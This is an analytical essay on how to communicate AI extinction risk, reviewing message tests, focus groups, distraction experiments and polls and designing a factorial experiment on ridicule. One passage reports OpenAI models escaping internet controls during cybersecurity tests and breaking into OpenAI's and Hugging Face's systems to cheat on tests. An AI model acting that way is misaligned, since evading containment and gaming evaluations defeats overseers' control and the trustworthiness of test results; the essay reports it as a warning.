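Much of the case for leading with everyday harms relies on a message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran on 20 and 21 October 2025. They recruited 1,063 people in the United States through five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

The test used 18 messages of about the same length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk, which includes extinction. Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

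This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Its main advantage is that people cannot call every message important, as they often do when they rate them one at a time.

Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, so their exact wording seems to have mattered little. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Participants more often picked messages from the other three themes as least compelling, and existential risk ranked last.

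Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, so the results are less uniform than the paper's abstract suggests when it says the theme did worst "across all demographics". Messages about inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34, while messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

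Trippenbach and colleagues also compared tactics, such as stressing a danger, appealing to a consensus or telling a story. They concluded that the theme mattered more than the tactic, because jobs and children beat the other themes whichever tactic the message used. This is some evidence that a message's subject affects at least how compelling people find it. But each theme had only three messages, so each tactic can have had only about one message per theme.

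A single message can change the result of such a comparison. One message about mental health read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People disliked it so much that it lowered the average for the whole theme. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning people chose the other two messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling.

The paper tests messages and also recommends a communications strategy. Trippenbach and colleagues come from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Seismic and Blue State both work on public communication, so they know how to write a campaign message, but they also had a view about which campaign to run. In *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications practitioner who admires the test describes the paper as "arguing for one mobilisation strategy".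 The ranking may still be right, but this is a reason for someone else to repeat the test with extinction messages written by people who believe in them.

### What does last place mean?

MaxDiff measures how messages compare with each other, so it cannot show whether any of them works. A message's score is the percentage of times people chose it as most compelling, minus the percentage of times they chose it as least compelling. Suppose that 10% of people would sign a petition without reading anything, and that a test compares four messages. If everyone correctly picks the same message as the one most likely to make them sign, that message scores 100%, even if reading it would raise the share who sign only to 11%.

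| Invented message | Would sign, if all the messages work | Would sign, if none of them works | MaxDiff score in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40% | 9% | +100 |
| Children | 30% | 8% | 0 |
| Weapons | 28% | 7% | 0 |
| Extinction | 25% | 6% | −100 |

MaxDiff scores compare the messages only with each other, so they could be identical whether all the messages work or none do. In the first case, the extinction message comes last even though it raises the share of people who sign from 10% to 25%. In the second, the jobs message comes first even though it puts people off. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need a control group that reads no message.

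The scores are also relative. Each question produces one "most compelling" and one "least compelling" message, so a message can only gain a point if another loses one. Even if all 18 messages were excellent, three would still rank at the bottom.

The October test included only 18 messages. Its 1,063 participants saw each one about 3,500 times in total, which is plenty to rank those 18 but gives much weaker evidence about extinction messages in general. Suppose that one in ten possible extinction messages would beat the best message about jobs. Three picked at random would include none of these 73% of the time (0.9³). Trippenbach and colleagues presumably chose more carefully than that, but they acknowledge that they could test only a small part of the possible range.

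Keeping the messages equally short may also have favoured familiar subjects. Most people can work out how a machine might take their job. They are less likely to know why one would kill them, and a single sentence has little room to explain. The comparison is therefore a fair test of slogans, but it shows little about how persuasive each risk would be in a speech or a book.

People's choices also don't always match what would move them, as the fake argument about music in the AI Impacts survey showed. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work but rarely saw it as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

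### What happened when British adults could sign a petition?

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, has tried to measure action more directly. In its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it planned to show different harms to different groups and then see whether people would sign a petition or join a campaign.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, describes a randomised trial that a lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The lab scored each AI harm on an index of participants' willingness to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

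Extinction came last in two countries and by two methods, which makes the low ranking more credible. But the rest of the order changed. Jobs came first in the American test but did only moderately well in Britain, where the top theme was one the American test hadn't included. Advocates who choose a theme because it came first should check which other themes were tested.

The score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scaled the index to the most successful harm. If so, the extinction text may still have moved some people. The gap in actual signatures would be more informative than the index.

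The post argues that events match the trial. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. This comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because marching takes much more time than signing a petition. The townspeople were also opposing a nearby project that their local officials could refuse. A protest against job losses across the whole economy might have been as small as PauseAI's.

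Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. This might explain why the extinction warning did badly, if people reacted to it with fear or helplessness instead. But the lab did not control who became angry, and people already inclined to sign may have been angrier. A warning about extinction could also make people angry if it stressed that a few companies are taking the risk on everyone's behalf.

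Even the founder who wrote the post doesn't want everyone to stop talking about extinction. The post credits the campaign group ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures by warning of catastrophe. A politician who spends half an hour with an expert may respond very differently from someone reading a short text in a survey.

### What changed after a real incident?

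Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will eventually support action on larger risks. Engagious tested a version of that idea in its dial tests with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The researchers expected a script to earn people's trust by starting with problems they already cared about, such as jobs, children and data centres. It could then raise catastrophic risks.

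That was not enough for conservatives in the first round, on 28 and 29 July 2026, when the script covered the everyday problems first and then the AI executives' warnings. They could agree with everything in the script about present harms and still think the talk of catastrophe was speculation.

The second round, on 13 and 20 August, replaced the executives with an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of it. During internal cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. They were mostly trying to cheat on the tests by finding the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its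 models were responsible. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

Most people in the second round had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The groups also began to mention films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. They noticed the resemblance to science fiction and still took the danger more seriously, which is some evidence against the theory that people dismiss the warning because of that resemblance.

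Both rounds covered broadly the same subject, so if the new evidence caused the change, how an advocate presents the subject can affect whether people believe it. But in the second script Engagious also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been ineffective, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Different participants in the second round, or other AI news in the intervening weeks, could also explain some of the change. Engagious did not randomly assign participants to scripts, and the published summary gives neither scores nor the number of participants.

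The incident is still the most plausible explanation, because participants reacted to it so strongly. A new story also gives people a reason to believe an old claim, rather than just rewording it, much as the comet's collision with Jupiter did for warnings about asteroids. But people could see the comet's effects for themselves, whereas most of these participants learned about Hugging Face only from a researcher. An incident may therefore not change public opinion much until somebody explains it.

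It is less clear how much the groups came to believe. The future problems in the script included people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself. The incident is direct evidence that AI can act against its makers' intentions and get past their defences, but weaker evidence that it would kill everyone, since the models were trying to pass a test. Someone could leave the focus group afraid of what hackers could do with AI and still find extinction far-fetched.

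People can also agree that an incident was alarming but disagree about what to do next. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the breach shows the need for openness and broad access to AI for every defender. Yudkowsky and Soares want almost the opposite.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and the groups doubted that too. They were skeptical of its promises of dramatic gains in health, longevity and food production, and they did not accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Part of the apparent resistance to extinction warnings may therefore be resistance to any enormous claim about AI.

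### Do people need to fear catastrophe to support safeguards?

In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies were government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of serious incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies, tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass their own safety laws, and more local say over data centres. In the second round, conservatives and liberals were again receptive to the specific measures. Conservatives preferred them to "more regulation" in general, though some liberals doubted the government could enforce them.

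If people already support those six policies for other reasons, an advocate who mainly wants the policies can leave extinction out without losing much. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that laws prompted by chatbot-related suicides could later help to catch more dangerous systems, if those laws require companies to test chatbots before release or let outsiders audit them. They admit that lawmakers might stop at age limits and parental controls.

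It is less useful to people who want to stop superintelligence, because none of the six policies would prevent a company from building one. However, some conservative men in the groups worried, on national security grounds, that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which is part of Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal.

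### Does extinction talk crowd out other worries?

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If that were true, advocates for different causes would be competing for the same limited public concern, and people who work on present harms would have good reason to scorn the warnings.

Hoes and Gilardi designed their three experiments largely to test this criticism. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening paragraphs to read like the New York Times.

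The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's views of present harms, compared with reading nothing. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these probabilities because they had registered 69 predictions in advance, and about three of those (69 × 0.05) would pass the usual test by luck.

| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
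|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How significant would their impact be? | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
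| How significant would their impact be? | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the May result on impact fits the criticism, and it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The headlines may have distracted Britons slightly, since half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, but chance is a simpler explanation. The only clear effect in the table is in the opposite direction, with people becoming a little more convinced that AI could cause present harms.

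People also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They thought the two would have about the same impact if they happened. This fits the low ranking of extinction in the message tests, because participants accepted that extinction would be serious but doubted that it would happen.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that this is the normal pattern, and that people who become worried about one danger from AI usually become more open to others. The post also objects to how Hoes announced the result on social media, where she wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". Its writer thought the phrase suggested that any bias was against the extinction warnings, which would make the finding more believable. The phrase is also a small example of ridicule, and Hoes used it just after showing that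 the warnings did no measurable harm to the causes she prefers. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Gilardi said more diplomatically that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy depends more on the reverse effect, in which hearing about jobs and children makes people more concerned about catastrophe, or at least more willing to support laws that would reduce the risk. Hoes and Gilardi's article mainly examines whether extinction headlines reduce concern about present harms, so it does little to settle whether this reverse effect occurs. The first dial test suggests that the effect is weak among conservatives, who heard about everyday harms first and still doubted the rest of what they heard.

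Distraction could also happen in institutions, where the experiments could not detect it. People can worry about two things at once, but regulators have limited budgets and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which it contrasts with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

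Other critics say that extinction talk distracts by generating hype and investment, because a technology that could end the world sounds powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. It adds that more investment would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

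Extinction warnings could even help other causes if they made institutions spend more time on AI overall. Suppose that without the warnings, a legislature would hold five hours of hearings on AI in a year, all about present harms. If the warnings raise the total to twelve hours and take up six of them, present harms get six hours instead of five. If the total rises only to eight and the warnings still take up six, present harms get two. A researcher could tell which is happening by counting the hours, but not by asking voters what worries them.

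## How can a test separate the framing from the subject?

To separate the framing from the subject, researchers have to change each independently and measure ridicule. No published study of AI warnings appears to have done this. Hoes and Gilardi changed the subject of their headlines but included no cause of extinction other than AI. Hou and colleagues came closer by changing the wording and the technology independently, but both technologies were kinds of AI, and neither team measured ridicule.

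A better experiment would be fairly easy to design, though it would need a lot of people.

### Which messages to compare

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different messages. As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains, any difference between the groups' answers is then due to the messages and random noise. The dispute over ridicule requires a factorial experiment, which varies several features of a message and uses every combination of them.

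Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta (2025), in *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response*, show why testing several factors in one experiment is efficient. They reanalysed an experiment in which 96 California lawyers each received an email from a supposed client wrongly accused of drunk driving. The emails signalled the client's race, gender and income in eight combinations, each sent to 12 lawyers. Lawyers answered 38% of the emails from clients with typically white names and 19% of those from clients with typically black names. The comparisons by race, gender and income each used all 96 lawyers, whereas three separate experiments would have needed about three times as many lawyers to be equally precise.

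An experiment on AI warnings could vary four features, which would make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Subject | Extinction from AI; extinction from an engineered pandemic; mass job losses from AI |
| Framing | Blunt; measured |
| Messenger | A leading scientist in the field; a campaigner |
| Evidence | None; a short account of a real incident |

The blunt and measured versions should make the same claim. A blunt one might read, "If companies build superintelligent AI, there's a one in five chance it kills every last one of us. Governments must ban it." A measured one might read, "If companies build superintelligent AI, I would put the risk of human extinction at about 20%. I believe governments should prohibit it." Both pandemic versions would begin, "If laboratories keep engineering deadlier viruses", with the same probability, outcome and request as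 the AI versions. Researchers who want to test the effect of stated certainty or the requested action can vary each as a separate feature.

The messengers should have equal authority on their respective subjects. An AI researcher is a better source on AI than on viruses, so each message should name a scientist in the relevant field.

To vary the evidence, half of the messages about AI could mention how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and half of those about pandemics could mention a virus that escaped from a laboratory. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* recommends giving or withholding information in this way to find out why a message has its effect. If blunt warnings draw more mockery than measured ones only when the messages omit the evidence, readers may be taking bluntness as a sign that the speaker has none.

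Each combination also needs several texts, because a single phrase can ruin a message, as the line about an AI therapist did in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. The climate message experiment in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) is weaker because it tested only one set of scenarios and one version of its narratives. People who believe in blunt warnings should write the blunt texts, since a half-hearted version would be an unfair test.

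Two more groups would serve as controls. One would read nothing. Some people will mock anything in a survey, so the other would read about something ordinary, such as a burst water main.

The choice of control can change the conclusion. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, Pink, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) tested four persuasive messages about COVID-19. Compared with reading nothing, three clearly made people more willing to take precautions. But so did a plain public health notice, and none of the four messages did significantly better than the notice.

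### Why include another cause of extinction?

Suppose people mock warnings of human extinction from AI far more than warnings of job losses from AI. They might find any talk of extinction absurd, or they might find it absurd only when AI is the cause. A test can distinguish these explanations by including a warning of extinction from an engineered pandemic. The table gives invented shares of readers who mock each warning.

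| What people find absurd | AI extinction | Pandemic extinction | Job losses from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 24% | 24% | 6% |
| Any grave warning about AI | 24% | 6% | 24% |
| Only the idea that AI could cause extinction | 24% | 6% | 6% |

Without the pandemic column, the top and bottom rows would be identical, yet they call for different responses. If extinction itself sounds absurd, advocates face a problem that people who warn about asteroids have overcome, and can learn from how those people did it. If only AI extinction sounds absurd, advocates probably need to explain better how a machine could kill people.

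A pandemic is an imperfect comparison because people remember COVID-19 and can picture a worse one. Some of the difference between responses to the two warnings would come from that memory. The memory is a real difference between the subjects, but the subject effect will depend on which other subject the researchers choose. Adding an asteroid warning would show how much that choice matters.

### Does the new wording change anything else?

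Readers infer more from a message than it states. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) gives the example of a survey that describes a fictional country as a democracy, which also makes readers more likely to think it is in Europe. If they oppose attacking it, they could be reacting to its supposed location instead of its system of government. Researchers showed some awareness of this problem in only 14% of the scenario-based experiments reviewed in the paper.

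In the AI experiment, blunt wording might make readers think the speaker expects disaster sooner. An engineered pandemic might bring terrorists to mind, and people might take it more seriously because it has a human villain. Researchers can check for these effects by asking readers about things the change should not have affected, such as when the speaker expects the disaster and how likely the speaker thinks it is. If readers of the blunt version recall a 60% risk and readers of the measured version recall 20%, the two groups have understood the speaker differently, even though both texts gave the same number.

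Dafoe and colleagues tested three remedies. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help. Specifying background details worked for those details and closely related ones, so every message could give the same date and name the same kind of culprit. The most thorough remedy was a story in which chance decides the feature of interest. For instance, readers could learn that the speaker recorded two versions of the warning and a radio station tossed a coin to choose which to broadcast. Readers of the blunt version would then have less reason to infer from its bluntness what sort of person was speaking. But the coin toss is odd and might strike some people as funny.

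An advocate who only wants to know which wording draws less ridicule can skip these remedies, because real audiences will make the same inferences. Researchers need them to attribute the ridicule to AI itself rather than to something readers assume along with it.

### How to measure ridicule

The survey should begin with an open question, such as "What went through your mind as you read this?", before it mentions absurdity, so that it doesn't suggest the idea. Coders would then mark each answer as mocking or not, without knowing which message the person had read. A computer could hide the subject by replacing words like "AI" and "virus" with "the danger". A joke about the *Terminator* would still reveal the subject, so coders will be less likely to recognize the framing than the subject.

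They also need a clear rule for telling ridicule from disagreement. "I doubt it" is disagreement, and "Back to your bunker, grandpa" is ridicule. "Well, there goes my pension" could come from someone who is amused, frightened or both, so it belongs in a separate category.

Even with a rule, coders will disagree. In a study of American political advertisements, research assistants agreed closely on the race and gender of the main speaker but very little on how "pushy" an advertisement was. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* reports a reliability of 0.22 for a single rating of pushiness, where 1 would be perfect. Averaging the ratings of k coders raises reliability from r, the value for one coder, to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.22, reaching 0.8 would take 15 coders. If better instructions raised r to 0.6, three coders would be enough.

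Coding errors usually make real differences look smaller. If coders miss a fifth of the mocking answers and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, true rates of 30% and 18% will show up as 27.5% and 18.5%, shrinking the gap from 12 points to 9.

After the open question, people would rate the warning from "completely sensible" to "completely absurd" and separately say how much they agreed with it. Someone can think the risk is really 2% and still find it sensible to worry.

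People may behave differently in front of others, so the survey should also ask whether they would post the warning under their own name, and whether they would defend it if a colleague laughed. Many will overestimate their courage, so it would be more realistic to put some of them in online chats of six people and record what they say about the message. One scornful comment can influence the whole chat, so the six reactions are not independent and the experiment needs more people. With m people in each chat and a correlation of ρ between their reactions, it needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many, which is twice as many for six people and a correlation of 0.2.

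Finally, everyone would estimate the risk of extinction from AI and from a pandemic, and say whether they support a ban on each activity. These answers matter because a message can avoid ridicule by being so bland that nobody notices it. If measured wording cut mockery from 30% to 18% but also cut support for a ban from 60% to 50%, many advocates would prefer the blunt version.

### Precautions before and after

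Researchers should publish their messages, coding rules, sample size and main comparisons before collecting any data. Otherwise they can search through subgroups until something looks interesting. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, suggests that many published interactions may have arisen this way, for instance when a researcher disappointed by the main result split the participants by their fathers' ages.

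A small separate group should first confirm that the blunt texts seem blunter than the measured ones. If readers can't tell them apart, a finding that framing makes no difference would be meaningless. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* also recommends testing in advance whether AI-written messages seem artificial, exaggerated or implausible. In an experiment on ridicule, some blunt messages may be deliberately exaggerated, but the researchers should know which ones.

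Any test of attention should come before the message, because people who find a warning silly may stop reading it carefully and fail a later test. Hou and colleagues tested comprehension after each article and excluded 25, 38, nine and ten people from the four main groups of 200. Suppose that 20% of every group had mocked what they read, and that mockers made up half of those excluded. The measured mockery rate would then be 13% in the group that lost 38 people and 19% in the group that lost nine.

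Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) lists these "experimenter demand effects" among the problems researchers should plan for. As one precaution, researchers could question participants again two weeks later, in a survey where AI is only one of several topics. This would also show whether the effects last. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock, 2016) reports 20 survey experiments in which persuasive information changed political opinions a little and the changes were not fleeting. Nobody knows whether this also applies to finding something laughable. In the follow-up, researchers could also ask whether participants had told anyone about the warning and, if so, whether as a joke.

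### A worked example

The main calculation needs only four groups. Suppose an experiment finds these shares of readers who mock the warning:

| | Blunt | Measured | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 30% | 18% | 24% |
| Engineered pandemic | 20% | 12% | 16% |
| Average | 25% | 15% | |

A stands for AI and P for pandemic, and the subscripts b and m stand for blunt and measured, so A<sub>b</sub> is 30%. Four quantities summarise the result.

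- Subject effect = (A<sub>b</sub> + A<sub>m</sub>)/2 − (P<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>m</sub>)/2 = 24 − 16 = 8 points
- Framing effect = (A<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>b</sub>)/2 − (A<sub>m</sub> + P<sub>m</sub>)/2 = 25 − 15 = 10 points
- Interaction = (A<sub>b</sub> − A<sub>m</sub>) − (P<sub>b</sub> − P<sub>m</sub>) = 12 − 8 = 4 points
- Gap left under the better framing = A<sub>m</sub> − P<sub>m</sub> = 18 − 12 = 6 points

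Both sides of the dispute would be partly right. People mock the AI warning more than the pandemic warning with either wording, but they mock both less when the wording is measured. Measured wording reduces ridicule of the AI warning by four points more than it does for the pandemic warning, which is the interaction. The remaining gap of six points is the most useful figure for an advocate who already uses measured wording, because it is the extra ridicule that the subject still attracts.

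The subject effect is eight points only if blunt and measured warnings are equally common. If three-quarters of the warnings people hear are blunt, the effect is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9 points. So the amount of ridicule researchers attribute to the subject depends partly on which framings they include.

Other results would support different conclusions. In this table, each pair of rates gives the blunt version first.

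| Invented result | AI | Pandemic | Subject effect | Framing effect | Interaction | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the subject matters | 24%, 24% | 16%, 16% | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Only the framing matters | 25%, 15% | 25%, 15% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bluntness hurts only the AI warning | 30%, 12% | 12%, 12% | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 |

If only the subject mattered, advocates would have no reason to argue over which of these two tones to use. AI would be no harder to warn about than a pandemic if only the framing mattered. The bottom row is the easiest to misread because it has the largest subject effect in the table, yet measured wording completely removes the extra ridicule. A researcher who reported only the subject effect would wrongly conclude that advocates could do little about the ridicule.

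Researchers define the interaction in different ways. *Reconciling design-based and model-based causal inferences for split-plot experiments* (2021) uses the difference between differences, which gives four points. Pashley and colleagues halve it, which gives two. They also describe effects on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios. Blunt wording multiplies ridicule of the AI warning by 30/18 and ridicule of the pandemic warning by 20/12, both about 1.67, so there is no interaction on that scale. Points are the right measure for predicting how many people in a room will laugh, but a four-point interaction would be weak evidence that people react to bluntness about AI in some special way.

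### How many people would it take?

Select Statistics' *Comparing Two Proportions* gives the usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates the researchers expect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80%. Distinguishing a ridicule rate of 20% from one of 15% requires n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900 people per group and 1,800 in total.

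Detecting an interaction of five points would take about four times as many people, or 7,200. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why. Suppose N people take part and individual answers have a standard deviation of σ. A framing effect compares two halves of the sample, so its standard error is √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N. An interaction combines the averages of four quarters, so its standard error is √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N. This is twice as large, so estimating the interaction as precisely as the framing effect takes four times as many people.

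The "16 times" in the title applies when the interaction is also half as large as the effect it is compared with, as it is for the subject effect in the worked example. For 80% power, that example would need roughly these numbers across all four groups:

| Quantity | Size | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 10 points | 490 |
| Subject effect | 8 points | 760 |
| Gap left under the better framing | 6 points | 2,200 |
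| Interaction | 4 points | 12,200 |

With only 760 people, the experiment would have about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. If it did, the estimated interaction would be more than three times too large on average, because only an estimate inflated by chance could reach statistical significance.

In small experiments, researchers may also mistakenly claim an interaction because one effect is significant and another isn't, an error Data Colada describes. With 150 people in each group, the 12-point framing effect for AI would be significant (p = 0.01), while the eight-point effect for pandemics would narrowly miss significance (p = 0.06). But a direct test of the difference between the two effects gives p = 0.5, so the data would provide no real evidence that framing matters for AI but not for pandemics.

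Hou and colleagues directly tested whether the effect of human-like wording differed between the two technologies. With 718 people in their four main groups, they could not tell either way for nine of 13 outcomes.

To detect a five-point interaction between framing and subject (AI or pandemic), the full experiment would need about 450 people for each of its 24 combinations, or 10,800 plus the controls. Hoes and Gilardi recruited that many. Tappin and Hewitt (2024), in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, assume a cost of 75 cents per respondent, so 10,800 people would cost $8,100. Open-ended questions and a follow-up would raise the price, but a large advocacy group could probably still afford it.

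### Could an experiment prove that ridicule is unavoidable?

Some advocates believe warnings that AI could cause human extinction will draw ridicule however they are worded. A single warning that avoided ridicule would disprove this, but no number of failed warnings could prove it, because an untried wording might still succeed.

The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a successful message. It must still say that AI may kill everyone; otherwise, a bland remark about responsible innovation would qualify. They must also name the audience, since a message that works on voters could fail with reporters. They can't demand zero ridicule, because some people will mock any warning, even one about a burst water main. A reasonable standard would be that the AI warning draws at most five points more ridicule than an equivalent warning about a pandemic.

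Researchers then have to show that the gap is small. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because a tiny experiment would almost never find one, however badly the message did. Suppose that 13% of 900 people mock an AI warning and 12% of another 900 mock the pandemic warning. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to +4 points, so the message meets the standard. With 100 people in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from about −8 to +10 points, which is too wide to show whether the message meets the standard.

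In the worked example, the measured AI warning misses the standard by a point. This would count against that wording, but someone could still write a better one.

Repeated failures are still informative. Suppose advocates submit several hundred of their best warnings, researchers pick 20 at random, and all 20 clearly fail. If more than 14% of the submitted warnings worked, the chance of drawing 20 failures would be below 5% (0.86²⁰). If researchers picked 60 and all failed, that 14% threshold would drop to about 5%. Such results would be good evidence that advocates' present messages rarely avoid ridicule, which is probably what many people mean by "unavoidable". They would not show that a new argument would fail, or that the same argument would fail after an event that changes what people find believable.

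### Why must the best message be tested again?

Someone who tests enough messages will find one that appears to succeed by luck. Suppose 50 warnings all have a true ridicule rate of 18%, and 400 people read each one. The observed rates will typically differ from 18% by about two points through chance alone. The lowest of the 50 will be about 14% on average, but a retest of that warning would average 18%.

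Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that it involves several errors, which matter for different decisions. Suppose message X really raises support for a ban by 12 points and message Y by 10, but in the test X scores 11 and Y scores 13. The campaign picks Y. The test has overstated Y's effect by three points, which matters to anyone who has to predict what Y will achieve. It has overstated the best available effect, X's 12 points, by one point. The campaign has also lost two points by not picking X, which Berman and colleagues call regret. Regret always equals the first error minus the second, here 3 − 1 = 2.

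In their simulations, picking the top scorer kept regret lowest. But the top score was a poor forecast unless the options differed greatly. When the options were nearly the same, it was more accurate to choose the winner with one part of the data and measure its effect with the rest. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a correction that adapts to how severe the bias is. For a campaign, the simplest solution is to pick the top scorer and then test it on new people against the message it would replace. About 550 people in each group would be enough to tell a ridicule rate of 18% from one of 12%.

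Pink and colleagues' COVID-19 research shows why the second test is worth the money. Participants rated how persuasive they found 56 messages, of which 31 drew on research about persuasion and 25 came from a pool of 600 written by members of the public. The five messages that did best overall all scored lower in the second round of ratings than in the first. A message about how fast the virus spread scored 0.48 points higher than the control on a nine-point scale in the first round and 0.02 points lower in the second. The second round included only people who were taking fewer precautions, so luck may not explain the whole drop. Four messages went on to experiments with 3,719 new participants, where they did not consistently outperform the standard notice.

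Theory is also not a good substitute for testing. According to the corrected figures in the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, common theories of what makes political ads persuasive explained at most 39% of the variation in how the ads changed votes, and none of it in one set of elections. Advocates who are sure that blunt warnings work, or that they backfire, may be relying on rules that hold only for one audience in one year.

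A message that beats the alternatives in two survey tests may still do less well in a real campaign. Tappin and Hewitt estimated the correlation between messages' effects in surveys and in the field at about 0.5. But they found only a handful of studies that had measured both, and they considered anything from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible.

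## How firm is support for a pause, and what does it imply for advocates?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, and most will choose a temporary ban if the only alternative is no regulation. Far fewer choose a ban when they could have safety rules instead. Support for a slower pace is fairly firm, but support for a halt depends heavily on the alternatives offered, so advocates have drawn quite different strategies from the same polls.

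### What do Americans want now?

In September 2026, CBS News found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar result from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September. Overall, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that 27% of adults thought the pace was about right.

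Whether a poll offers that middle answer affects its result. The AI Policy Institute, an American polling and research group, reports a more dramatic result on its website, with 82% preferring to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. Only 10% gave any other answer, so the question probably had no option like "about right".

People also want the government to do more. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

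None of this amounts to support for a pause, because people who think AI is developing too fast may want it to slow down rather than stop.

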